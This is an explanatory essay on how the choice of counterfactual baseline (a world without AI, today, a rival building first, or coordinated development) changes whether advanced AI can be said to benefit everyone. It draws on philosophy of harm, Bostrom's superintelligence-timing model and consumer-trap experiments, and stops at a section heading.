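# Counterfactual baselines for judging whether advanced AI benefits everyone

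## What a claim of benefit compares

A baseline is the situation someone compares an outcome with when calling it a benefit or a harm. A drug that leaves a patient in moderate pain has helped her if she would otherwise be in agony, and has hurt her if she would otherwise be well. The choice of baseline now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because frontier developers (companies that train some of the most capable AI models) promise that advanced AI will benefit humanity, or everyone. People who defend or attack that promise use at least three baselines: a world without advanced AI, the world as it is now, and a world in which a competing developer builds advanced AI first. Whether the same future counts as a benefit or a harm can depend on which of these baselines is used.

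### The wording of the pledges

OpenAI's mission, set out in its Charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits OpenAI to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* instead describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but keeps the promise to benefit all of humanity. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) repeated that promise in June 2026.

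Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". Willison (2026) reproduced the company's incorporation documents. The earliest, from 2021, gives the aim as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but every later version up to 2024 refers to long-term benefit instead. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company hopes its models will have, the mission is that the world "safely makes the transition" through transformative AI.

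None of these sentences contains a baseline, so a reader learns who is to benefit and from what, but not what the outcome is supposed to be better than. The word "improvement" comes closest, since improving something ordinarily means leaving it better than it was, but Anthropic dropped that word. The gap matters outside philosophy too. In November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reported experts' view that the company's governance gives it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

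The two companies' similar-sounding pledges also differ in what is supposed to provide the benefit, so they can call for different tests. In OpenAI's sentence it is AGI itself, whoever builds it, and OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". The obvious comparison is with a world without AGI. In Anthropic's statement of purpose it is the company's own development of AI, so the obvious comparison is with a world in which Anthropic doesn't develop AI, though somebody else may well do so.

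### Benefit as a difference between two worlds

Philosophers have worked out what such a comparison involves, mostly while arguing about harm. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018) describes the counterfactual comparative account as probably the most widely held view. A counterfactual is what would have happened without a given act or event. On this account, an event benefits a person overall if and only if she would have been worse off without it, and harms her overall if and only if she would have been better off without it.

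The philosopher Neil Feit puts the account in terms of amounts, in a formula that Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, set out before criticising his use of it:

value of event E for person S = S's well-being, given E − S's well-being at the nearest possible world without E

A positive result is a benefit and a negative result is a harm. "Well-being" is how well a life goes for the person living it, according to whichever theory of well-being one prefers. A "possible world" is a complete way things could have gone, and the "nearest" one is, roughly, the one most like the world in which E happens, except that E and its consequences are absent.

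The word "overall" means that the formula applies to the sum of harms and benefits. Carlson notes that someone who saves your life but breaks your leg in the process has probably benefited you overall, although he has also harmed you. Likewise, an AI system that puts a translator out of work and later finds a treatment for her illness harms her in one way and benefits her in another.

The account measures the distance between an outcome and its fallback, not how good the outcome is. Carlson illustrates this with a game of darts. Hitting board 1 pays $1,000, hitting a thin ring around it pays $1,200, and hitting board 2 pays $100. Suppose that a player who hits board 1 would otherwise have hit the ring, and that a player who hits board 2 would otherwise have hit nothing. Then hitting board 1 harms the player and hitting board 2 benefits her, though nobody has any reason to prefer board 2.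 Carlson takes this as a serious objection to the account, since people ordinarily have reason to choose what benefits them over what harms them. One can instead keep the account and conclude only that a benefit measured against one option's own fallback does not rank that option against the others. Even if a developer shows that its AI leaves people better off than they would otherwise have been, it has not yet shown that it chose a good way to build that AI.

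### Before and after, and fixed standards

Everyday talk about technology often uses a simpler before-and-after comparison. Altman and Pachocki illustrate OpenAI's mission with a rural American town in the 1920s, before and after the power lines arrived. By the end of the century, they write, the average lifespan had risen by about 23 years and average real income by about 50%. They attribute much of this to improvements in healthcare, sanitation and living standards, many of which electrification enabled or sped up. Comparing the two dates cannot show how much of the gain was due to electricity.

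Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, calls the underlying rule the simple temporal account, on which an act harms someone if and only if it leaves her worse off than before. The rule needs no guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but it fails in a case he names Slow Decline. A patient has a disease that makes her feel worse and worse, and her doctor gives her a treatment that slows her decline but doesn't stop it. She is worse off after the treatment than before, so the rule counts the treatment as a harm, when plainly the disease harmed her. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones. A before-and-after comparison can also make a technology look beneficial when it actually slowed an improvement that would have happened anyway.

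Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives a serious defence of before-and-after comparison, but as a test of whether a person suffers harm, not of whether somebody harmed her. She proposes that a person suffers harm if her life contains ill-being or if her well-being is lower than it was before. In a case much like Slow Decline, Unruh argues that the patient suffers harm because she has lost well-being, but that it does not follow that the doctor harmed her. The pledges concern what AI does for people, so her account gives little support to before-and-after comparison as a test of them. It does give a reason to track who ends up worse off than they are today, whatever the cause.

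Other philosophers do not use a shifting comparison. Unruh defines a non-comparative account as one on which a person suffers harm if and only if she is badly off, and lists Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman among its defenders. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, holds that an action harms a person if it causes her pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if it also leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been. To benefit someone is to cause her to be in a good state. If a comparison is needed, Harman proposes a fixed one, with life in a healthy bodily state. A surgeon who removes a swollen appendix therefore harms the patient, but permissibly, because the patient would otherwise have suffered more and died.

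Harman states that she does not use "benefit" to include relieving a harm. On her terms, a developer that only spared people a worse world would have a justification for what it did, perhaps a strong one, but would not have benefited them.

Non-comparative accounts have difficulty with losses from a high starting point. Unruh's example is a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent and not badly off, yet she seems to have suffered a harm. Shiffrin is prepared to resist that sort of intuition, and counts it against comparative accounts that they treat a billionaire's loss of a thousand dollars as a harm. If AI makes prosperous people somewhat less prosperous but leaves them comfortable, they have lost by it on a comparative account, but may have suffered no harm on a purely non-comparative one. In *Shape how AI meets the world*,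 Anthropic says it wants powerful AI to go "well for everyone", which fits the non-comparative reading better because things can go well without going better than something else.

### Which alternative world

"Benefit" in the pledges most naturally means a difference that AI makes, which points to the counterfactual account. Someone who adopts it still has to decide what "without it" means. If a particular developer does not build advanced AI, perhaps nobody does, perhaps a competitor does, or perhaps the developers agree on a slower pace. The formula uses the nearest of these worlds. Which one is nearest depends on disputed facts about competitors, governments and money. It also depends on whether the event being removed is "this company builds it" or "anyone builds it", because a competitor could still build it in the first case but not in the second.

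The event also lies largely in the future, so the comparison needs an extra step. Carlson asks whether escaping from a North Korean labour camp would benefit you. The right comparison is between the world in which you escape and what would have happened in that world had you stayed. The actual world is the wrong baseline, because in it you were never in a camp. Similarly, a person judging a pledge about advanced AI should first picture the future in which the developer builds it, and then remove the developer's act from that future. If competitors are a few months behind at that point, the result will be very different from a continuation of today's world.

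There may be no single answer to what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) challenges the counterfactual account of benefit on the grounds that physical processes may be chancy. What a dozen companies and governments would have done is hardly more settled than the outcome of a chancy process. One can weight the possible alternatives by their probabilities, but then the dispute is about those probabilities.

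In practice, people choose a world to compare against. The no-AI baseline is how people would have fared if nobody had built advanced AI. The present-day baseline is how they fare now, or fared on some stated date. This is the before-and-after comparison, and the only one of these baselines that is not counterfactual. The rival-first baseline is how they would have fared if a competing developer had built advanced AI first. The list should also include a coordination baseline, which is how people would have fared if developers or states had agreed to build more slowly or under shared rules. OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki take this possibility seriously and call for an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

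Philosophers disagree about whether any of these baselines is the correct one. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, argues against Alastair Norcross's view that acts benefit or harm only relative to a chosen alternative. Preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced, makes choosing a baseline even harder.

### Ana, Ben and Chi

This example shows how much a claim of benefit can depend on the choice of baseline. Its numbers are invented and are not a forecast. Ana, Ben and Chi each have a well-being of 50 today. The other rows give their well-being in 2040 in four possible worlds. "Our developer" is the company whose claim of benefit we are judging.

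| World | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 2040: our developer builds advanced AI | 90 | 52 | 40 | 182 |
| 2040: nobody builds advanced AI | 60 | 55 | 45 | 160 |
| 2040: a rival builds it first | 40 | 20 | 30 | 90 |
| 2040: coordinated building | 80 | 65 | 60 | 205 |

Suppose our developer does build advanced AI, so that Ana is at 90, Ben at 52 and Chi at 40. Each person's gain is their outcome minus their baseline.

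| Baseline | Ana | Ben | Chi | Total | Who gains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Rival-first | +50 | +32 | +10 | +92 | All three |
| Present-day | +40 | +2 | −10 | +32 | Ana and Ben |
| No-AI | +30 | −3 | −5 | +22 | Ana |
| Coordination | +10 | −13 | −20 | −23 | Ana |

Each row compares the same outcome with a different baseline. Compared with the rival-first world, the developer can truthfully say that everyone has benefited. Compared with today, two of the three people have. Compared with a world without advanced AI, only Ana has, and Ben and Chi would have been better off if nobody had built it. Compared with coordinated building, only Ana gains, and the total also falls, from 205 to 182.

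AI leaves Ben three points worse off in 2040, because he would have reached 55 without it. He is still slightly better off than he is today, so he might well thank AI for the improvement. His case is the reverse of Slow Decline, because a rising trend hides a small harm. Chi's case is closer to Slow Decline. She falls ten points from today but would have fallen five without AI, so the before-and-after figure is double the harm that AI has done her relative to the no-AI world.

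In this example, everyone in the coordinated world is better off than they are today, than they would be without AI, and than they would be if a rival had built it first. Our developer's version of advanced AI does not benefit everyone on all three of these usual baselines. The numbers are invented, so they are no evidence that coordination would work out this well. But the example does show that if we compare an outcome only with worse worlds, we can miss a better one.

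### What "everyone" adds

A promise to benefit humanity might refer to total or average well-being, but a promise to benefit all of humanity, or everyone, is harder to keep because every person must be better off in the outcome than in the baseline world. The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which gathered outside views and made recommendations to OpenAI, relayed the concern that "all" too often ends up meaning "some".

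Total well-being can rise even when some people lose. Compared with the no-AI baseline, our developer raises the total by 22 points but makes two people out of three worse off. "Advanced AI benefits humanity" is then true if it refers to the total, but "advanced AI benefits everyone" is false. Ana gains 30 points while Ben and Chi lose eight between them, so if well-being could be transferred like money, Ana could make up their losses, give them a little more, and still be well ahead. This would not work against the coordination baseline, where her gain of 10 cannot cover losses of 33.

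A person-by-person comparison also needs the same people in both scenarios, and future generations don't meet that condition. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry "The Nonidentity Problem" explains that who comes into existence depends on the exact timing and manner of conception, and almost any large change in how people live alters both. Derek Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Advanced AI would presumably affect who is born at least as much, by changing where people work, whom they meet and when they have children.

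We can add to the example a girl named Dee, who is born in 2035 only in the world where our developer builds advanced AI. Her well-being in 2040 is 30. Feit holds that her well-being in the no-AI world is zero, because a person who does not exist has neither pleasures nor pains. On this view, AI has benefited Dee by 30 points. It would also have benefited her in any future that left her life worth living, however poor that future was, so the test is far too easy to pass. Carlson and Johansson reply that she has no level of well-being in the no-AI world, zero or otherwise. They point out that Michael Jackson does not now have zero wealth, which would make him poorer than most Americans and richer than some; he has no place on the scale. If they are right, there is nothing to subtract, and the formula yields no benefit and no harm for Dee.

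Under Harman's account, AI harms Dee if it causes her pain or an early death, even though she would not have existed without it. Another option is to compare how well off people are in each world, regardless of who they are. Many philosophers do this, but it gives up the claim about each person that "everyone" was meant to express.

The problem is limited for a claim about 2040, since everyone who will be an adult that year is already alive. It grows for claims about later dates, and a pledge about the "long-term benefit of humanity" is largely about people like Dee.

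## Compared with a world without advanced AI

People who claim that AI will leave everyone better off than they would be without it seldom describe the world without it. They may mean a world where nobody invented systems like ChatGPT, one where development stops at today's level, or one where advanced AI arrives some years later. Whether an outcome counts as a benefit or a harm can depend on which of these worlds they mean.

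### Never invented, stopped or delayed

Suppose Eli, a translator, lost most of his clients to chatbots before 2026. Developers then build advanced AI in the 2030s, and cheaper goods and better medicine partly make up for his loss. The table gives his well-being in four worlds, again with invented numbers.

| World | Eli in 2040 | Eli in 2050 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advanced AI arrives in the 2030s | 52 | 55 |
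| Nobody ever invents AI | 60 | 60 |
| Development stops at today's level | 45 | 45 |
| Advanced AI arrives ten years later, better built | 45 | 70 |

In 2040, Eli is eight points worse off than he would be if nobody had ever invented AI, because he would have kept his profession. He is seven points better off than if development had stopped at today's level, because he would have lost his clients anyway and received nothing in return. Compared with a ten-year delay, he is seven points ahead in 2040 and 15 points behind in 2050.

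The never-invented world is useful for judging the AI industry's whole record, but it can't guide a decision now, because nobody can un-invent the current models. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, the world where nobody builds advanced AI was a stopped world, since all three start from today, when chatbots already exist. The delayed world matters most for deciding how fast to develop advanced AI.

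### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed comparison with a world that forgoes advanced AI. His earlier work did much to spread the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In this paper, he considers when, if ever, people should launch superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field.

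In the world without advanced AI that Nick Bostrom uses as a baseline, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades from disease, old age or accident. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

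Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

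(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < about 97%

The general condition allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much superintelligence is assumed to extend life. If it extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%, or to 67% if each year were also twice as good.

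These thresholds concern people's prospects, which can improve even when the most likely outcome is worse. At a 90% risk of extinction, the average person could expect 140 more years of life instead of 40, but there would be a 90% chance that everyone died immediately. Launching would improve every living person's prospects while very probably harming all of them, so a developer that pledged only to improve people's prospects could keep that pledge and still kill everyone. Replying to critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, and that the figure shows only where life expectancy stops rising.

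### The same launch against a delay

The 97% figure also depends on comparing a launch now with no launch ever. In Bostrom's second model people can wait while safety researchers reduce the risk, though some of them die of ordinary causes in the meantime. If p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, a person's expected remaining years with a launch at time t are

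E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second term is the 1,400 years after the launch, multiplied by her chance of still being alive then and by the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the added risk that she dies before the launch.

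Suppose that the risk is 50% today and that safety work reduces it by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula puts the best launch date 9.4 years away, and gives these expectations:

| Choice | Expected years of life left |
|---|---:|
| Never launch | 40 |
| Launch now | 700 |
| Launch in 9.4 years | about 910 |

Launching advanced AI now gives the average person 660 more years of life than never launching it, but about 210 fewer than waiting 9.4 years. By the end of that wait, the risk of catastrophe would be about 19%, and about a fifth of the people now alive would have died of ordinary causes. Whether an immediate launch is a huge benefit or a serious harm therefore depends on the no-AI baseline, even when the model, values and medical assumptions stay the same.

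Other assumptions change the best launch date. In the same case, Bostrom's wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people value each later year 3% less than the one before. It falls to 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if extra years also matter less to people who already have many. With a 50% risk that never falls, the basic model favours launching at once, but adding the 3% discount makes never launching the better choice. Long waits are generally worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety work progresses at a middling pace, because a short wait is enough if progress is fast and even a long one barely reduces the risk if progress is very slow.

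Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly until one exists and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely, though he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

No single launch date for advanced AI is best for everyone. Bostrom finds that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. A ten-year delay might greatly improve a 20-year-old's chances, but many 85-year-olds would die before it ended. The pledge to benefit everyone therefore can't be kept if it means giving each person the launch date that is best for them.

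### Future people, consent and the option of waiting

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom's calculation gives that no weight. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier papers helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Many people now alive care what happens after their deaths, so ignoring future generations also ignores some of what living people want.

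Even a modest concern for later generations delays the optimal launch. One reader in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reworked the basic model by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. (The reader also found an error in one of the published delays, which is given as 14.3 years but should be about 31.4 by the formula.) With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the optimal launch moves from eight months away to 11 years. Remaining life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch, by Bostrom's formula, falls from 19% to about 6%. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

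Bostrom replies that the interests of existing people are only one part of ethics, but one worth analysing separately, and that he has examined the long-term view elsewhere. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper is a poor test of a pledge to provide "long-term benefit". His critics face a difficulty too, because on Carlson and Johansson's view people who never come into existence have not lost anything. Bostrom's restriction to existing people is therefore close to what "everyone" means in a person-by-person comparison. Those who think extinction is worse than eight billion early deaths need a reason from outside this kind of comparison.

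Consent is a separate problem. A heart patient can refuse surgery and keep her baseline, the months or years she has left, but nobody could refuse a launch of superintelligence, because it would expose the whole population to the risk. Haggstrom suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life, though he offers no survey to support this. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

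In the online discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit made the related criticism that the surgery analogy gives the patient's own preferences no role. Bostrom answered that a patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still analyse the odds to help her, whoever ought to decide. A pledge of universal benefit tends to obscure the difference between benefiting people and having the right to decide for them. A launch might be good for people who would have voted against it, but showing this doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on them. Haggstrom's majority would not fully solve this problem, since the minority would face the same risk.

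A higher average life expectancy does not mean that everyone benefits. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of people who die. One critic pointed out that the simple model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone like a certainty of killing 97% of people and giving the rest very long lives, a trade that almost everybody would find monstrous. Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance.

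Several critics objected that medicine could advance without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, so superintelligence and ordinary death are not the only choices. Bostrom partly allows for this. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to survive that long. But he thinks longevity research has been slow, and his main models keep ordinary mortality at today's level until AI changes it. Someone more hopeful about medicine should set the no-AI baseline higher and accept less risk from AI.

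He also doubts that a pause would go as planned. Work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. Enforcing a worldwide halt might require a dangerously powerful authority, and a temporary halt might become permanent. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance abruptly when it ends.

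Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are. They matter to the choice of baseline because developers won't stop of their own accord, so any world without advanced AI has to include whatever stopped them. A delay in which inspectors check idle data centres in the United States and China is a very different baseline from one in which both countries continue in secret. In a third kind of delay, which Bostrom considers relatively attractive, the leading developer uses up its head start on extra precautions. He says any such head start is currently a matter of months.

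### What trials of AI access can measure

Experiments might replace some of the assumptions in a calculation like Bostrom's, and there are many randomized trials of AI. In one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students unrestricted use of a chatbot. After the researchers withdrew it, those students' maths scores were 17% lower, according to the summary in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025).

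A trial of this kind can show what access to AI does for a student, but not whether she would be better off in a world without AI, because the students in the comparison group live in a world with AI too. Both groups will apply to the same universities and employers, which AI may already have changed. Any effect AI has equally on both groups cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's.

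The gap can be written down. Let u(a, s) be a person's well-being, where a is 1 if she uses AI and 0 if she doesn't, and s is the share of other people who use it. A trial estimates u(1, s) − u(0, s), but the no-AI baseline calls for u(1, s) − u(0, 0), which has two parts:

u(1, s) − u(0, 0) = [u(1, s) − u(0, s)] + [u(0, s) − u(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the trial's result. The second is how other people's use of AI affects someone who doesn't use it. This effect is positive if their AI finds a drug that cures her, and negative if it lets her competitors undercut her. Researchers can measure more of this effect by assigning AI to whole schools or towns instead of individuals, but these groups still belong to an economy that uses AI, and there is no world without AI to compare them with.

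### What people would pay for everyone to quit

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate the second bracket for social media. It starts from the point that standard measures of what a product is worth to consumers take other people's use of it as given. They count what a user would lose if she alone gave up the product, but miss what she loses because others have it.

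*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes for a general audience their experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they would later draw an amount at random and offer it only to those whose answers implied they would accept. Next they asked how much students would need if the researchers also asked other participants at the university to deactivate, which some would presumably agree to do. Finally they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants on campus, including themselves, deactivate.

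| Four-week arrangement | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---:|---:|
| User quits alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| User quits and some others do too | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| All participants quit, average for users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| All participants quit, average including non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user therefore put a positive value on her account and a negative value on TikTok's presence on campus. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product they would prefer did not exist. Taken at face value, the first and third rows also give the missing bracket. A user who wants $55 to leave TikTok alone, and would pay $24 for everyone to leave, behaves as if other people's use would cost her $79 once she had left. The same sum for Instagram is $53. Asked why they stayed on a platform they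 wished did not exist, users most commonly cited fear of missing out.

The valuations come from students on a campus and concern a four-week break, so they are limited evidence of how people elsewhere would value a world in which TikTok never existed. Among TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on the platform when money was involved, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46% and 57%, so neither measure is consistently higher. The two measures gave similar results for Maps, a non-social app that the researchers included for comparison. Only 5% of respondents would rather live without it, so the students were not simply hostile to technology.

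Widespread use of a product is weak evidence that it benefits its users compared with a world without it. More than a billion people use AI, and each may have good reason to, given that the others do. Most measures of AI's popularity or value to its users don't show whether those users would prefer that nobody had it.

### Parents and the AI rat race

Some of the same economists worked on the study of AI adoption, in which Bursztyn and colleagues asked American parents of teenagers for the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents gave a price for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI. A random draw again gave parents a reason to answer honestly. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers, and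 was more than 60% higher when 80% of them used AI than when 20% did.

All the parents read that AI improves students' performance in writing and language tasks while they use it. The researchers told about half of the parents, chosen at random, that students with access to a chatbot had later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning without it. On average, those parents came to believe that unrestricted AI damages such skills, but they offered practically the same amount for the subscription as the other parents. When asked whether they would prefer that no student could use AI and that all learned as they had before, 57% of them said yes, compared with 44% of the parents who had not read about the risk.

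Further experiments made it unlikely that parents were simply treating other families' choices as a sign of the product's quality. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly raise their opinion of the product or reduce their support for a ban. About a fifth of the parents who let their child use AI while preferring a ban mentioned the danger of falling behind when asked why.

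This study comes about as close as anyone has to testing AI against a world without it, but it is still some way off. The question about a ban covered only schools, and parents answered it with no money at stake, so there is no AI equivalent of the $24 for TikTok. Only half of the people who attempted a comprehension question about the subscription offer got it right and could continue. Without the warning about risk, most parents did not want a ban. The study shows that parents can be willing to pay for AI and still wish that no student had it, as one would expect in a trap.

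Opinion polls are easier to find but harder to interpret. Gallup (2026) reported that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* put the share among all US adults at nearly four in ten, up from 31%. Two people who agree about every effect AI has had can still answer differently if one compares today with 2021 and the other compares it with a 2026 without chatbots. A poll could state its baseline by asking people whether they would rather live in a world where nobody had AI, as the economists did with TikTok.

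### Nozick's land and Cohen's objection

Even perfect measurements would leave open whether a world without AI is a fair standard to hold developers to. Political philosophers have debated a similar question about property. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered how anyone could come to own something unowned, such as land, when taking it ends everyone else's freedom to use it. John Locke had required the taker to leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick's version, known as his proviso, requires that others be no worse off than if the land had stayed in common use. Someone whose taking would leave others worse off may still take the land if he compensates them. Nozick thought the proviso was easy to satisfy in practice, because private property makes an economy so much more productive.

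A frontier developer may be claiming something that latecomers can't also have, though it is a commanding position in a new industry rather than a field. It also trains its models largely on text that other people wrote. If its defence is that nobody will be worse off than they would be without advanced AI, it is using Nozick's proviso. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chi, the developer fails this test unless Ana compensates Ben and Chi for their losses. If she gives them a total of eight of her 90 points, she has 82, Ben has 55 and Chi has 45, and the developer satisfies the proviso.

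G. A. Cohen objects in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that this comparison includes only one alternative. He imagines two people living off common land. One takes it over, organises the work more productively, keeps most of the extra produce, and pays the other slightly more than she had before. This satisfies Nozick's proviso. But the second person might have organised the work just as well if she had taken the land first, or the two might have owned it jointly and shared the gains. She is worse off than under either arrangement, and the proviso takes neither into account. In effect, whoever takes the land first may keep nearly all the gains. Cohen adds that the second person now works under someone else's direction, a loss that a comparison of incomes leaves out.

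Cohen's objection has force in the case of AI because of the coordinated world, where Ana has 80, Ben 65 and Chi 60. After compensation, Ana is two points better off in our developer's world than she would be under coordination, but Ben is ten points worse off and Chi is 15 points worse off. Ben and Chi have exactly what they would have had without advanced AI, though it could have improved both their lives with little loss to Ana. The developer can truthfully say that it has made nobody worse off than in a world without advanced AI, but Ben and Chi can reply that a world without advanced AI was never the only alternative.

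Nozick's defenders can answer that people have no claim to a share of gains that somebody else's work created. That reply is stronger for gains from a developer's own engineering than for gains from the public's text or from arriving first. They can also point out that if the objection means nobody may be worse off than under any alternative, it rules out coordination too, since Ana does better, at 90, when our developer builds AI and pays no compensation. Cohen's argument is more persuasive as a reason to compare people's losses across the arrangements that were really possible. Ana is ten points worse off under coordination than in our developer's uncompensated world, while Ben is 13 points better off and Chi is 20 points better off. Whether coordination was possible depends on governments and companies, and Ben and Chi have a much weaker complaint if nobody could have brought it about.

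Nozick sometimes compared an invention with a world in which someone else would have made it later. He recognised that a permanent patent would wrong people who might have made the same invention independently, and suggested that patents should last roughly as long as that would have taken. By that reasoning, a developer whose competitors are six months behind can take credit for the benefits of having advanced AI six months sooner, but not for all the benefits compared with a world without it.

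## Compared with the world as it is now

Anyone can look up how many people have jobs today, what they earn and how long they live, whereas nobody can observe a world without AI. So if a developer promises to leave everyone better off than they are now, other people can check whether it has done so. The weakness of this baseline is that the world would change by 2040 whatever the developer did.

### Frozen, projected and moving baselines

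"Now" can mean several things. A frozen baseline compares every later outcome with how each person fared on a stated date. A projected baseline continues the trends of that date, so someone whose income had been growing by 2% a year counts as a loser if it grows by only 1%. A moving baseline is reset at each assessment, so a review in 2030 compares 2030 with 2026, and a review in 2034 compares 2034 with 2030.

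A pledge to improve on today's conditions is easy to keep wherever life was already improving. By United Nations estimates, deaths of children under five fell from 93 per 1,000 births in 1990 to 37 in 2022. A promise that fewer children will die in 2040 than today would probably come true even if AI contributed nothing.

A projected baseline corrects for this, but it is a forecast, so it lacks some of the certainty that made the present attractive as a baseline. It also requires a choice of which trends to continue, and AI progress was already one of them in 2026. If the projection includes rapid AI progress, the baseline contains much of what the developer is promising to deliver, and little remains to count as a benefit. If it assumes that AI stays as it is, it amounts to a no-AI baseline in which development stops at today's level.

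A Californian court case shows how much the frozen and projected versions can differ. The state's air regulator had ordered truck and bus owners to cut emissions, and later relaxed some of the deadlines. According to Nossaman's *California Court Complicates Environmental Baseline Determinations*, the court upheld a baseline that left out cuts the rule required but owners had not yet made. Against that baseline, a delay looks harmless as long as the air gets no dirtier than it was, but it is a loss compared with the air Californians would have breathed under the original deadlines.

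### Two changes in one number

Let W₀ be a person's well-being today, W₁ her well-being in 2040 with advanced AI, and N₁ her well-being in 2040 without it. Then

W₁ − W₀ = (W₁ − N₁) + (N₁ − W₀)

The first bracket is the effect of AI, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. A before-and-after comparison gives only their sum.

In the invented example of Ana, Ben and Chi, Chi falls from 50 to 40. AI causes five points of that fall, and something else, perhaps the closure of her town's main employer, causes the other five. A government that blamed AI for all ten points might ban it, hoping to keep Chi at 50, but she would still fall to 45.

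Ben gained two points, but he would have gained five without AI, so AI left him three points worse off. His loss is much harder to notice than Chi's, because nothing in his life is worse than it was before.

The two methods give the same result only if nothing would have changed without AI. That may be nearly true over a month, but it is very unlikely over 14 years.

### The rule in cost-benefit analysis

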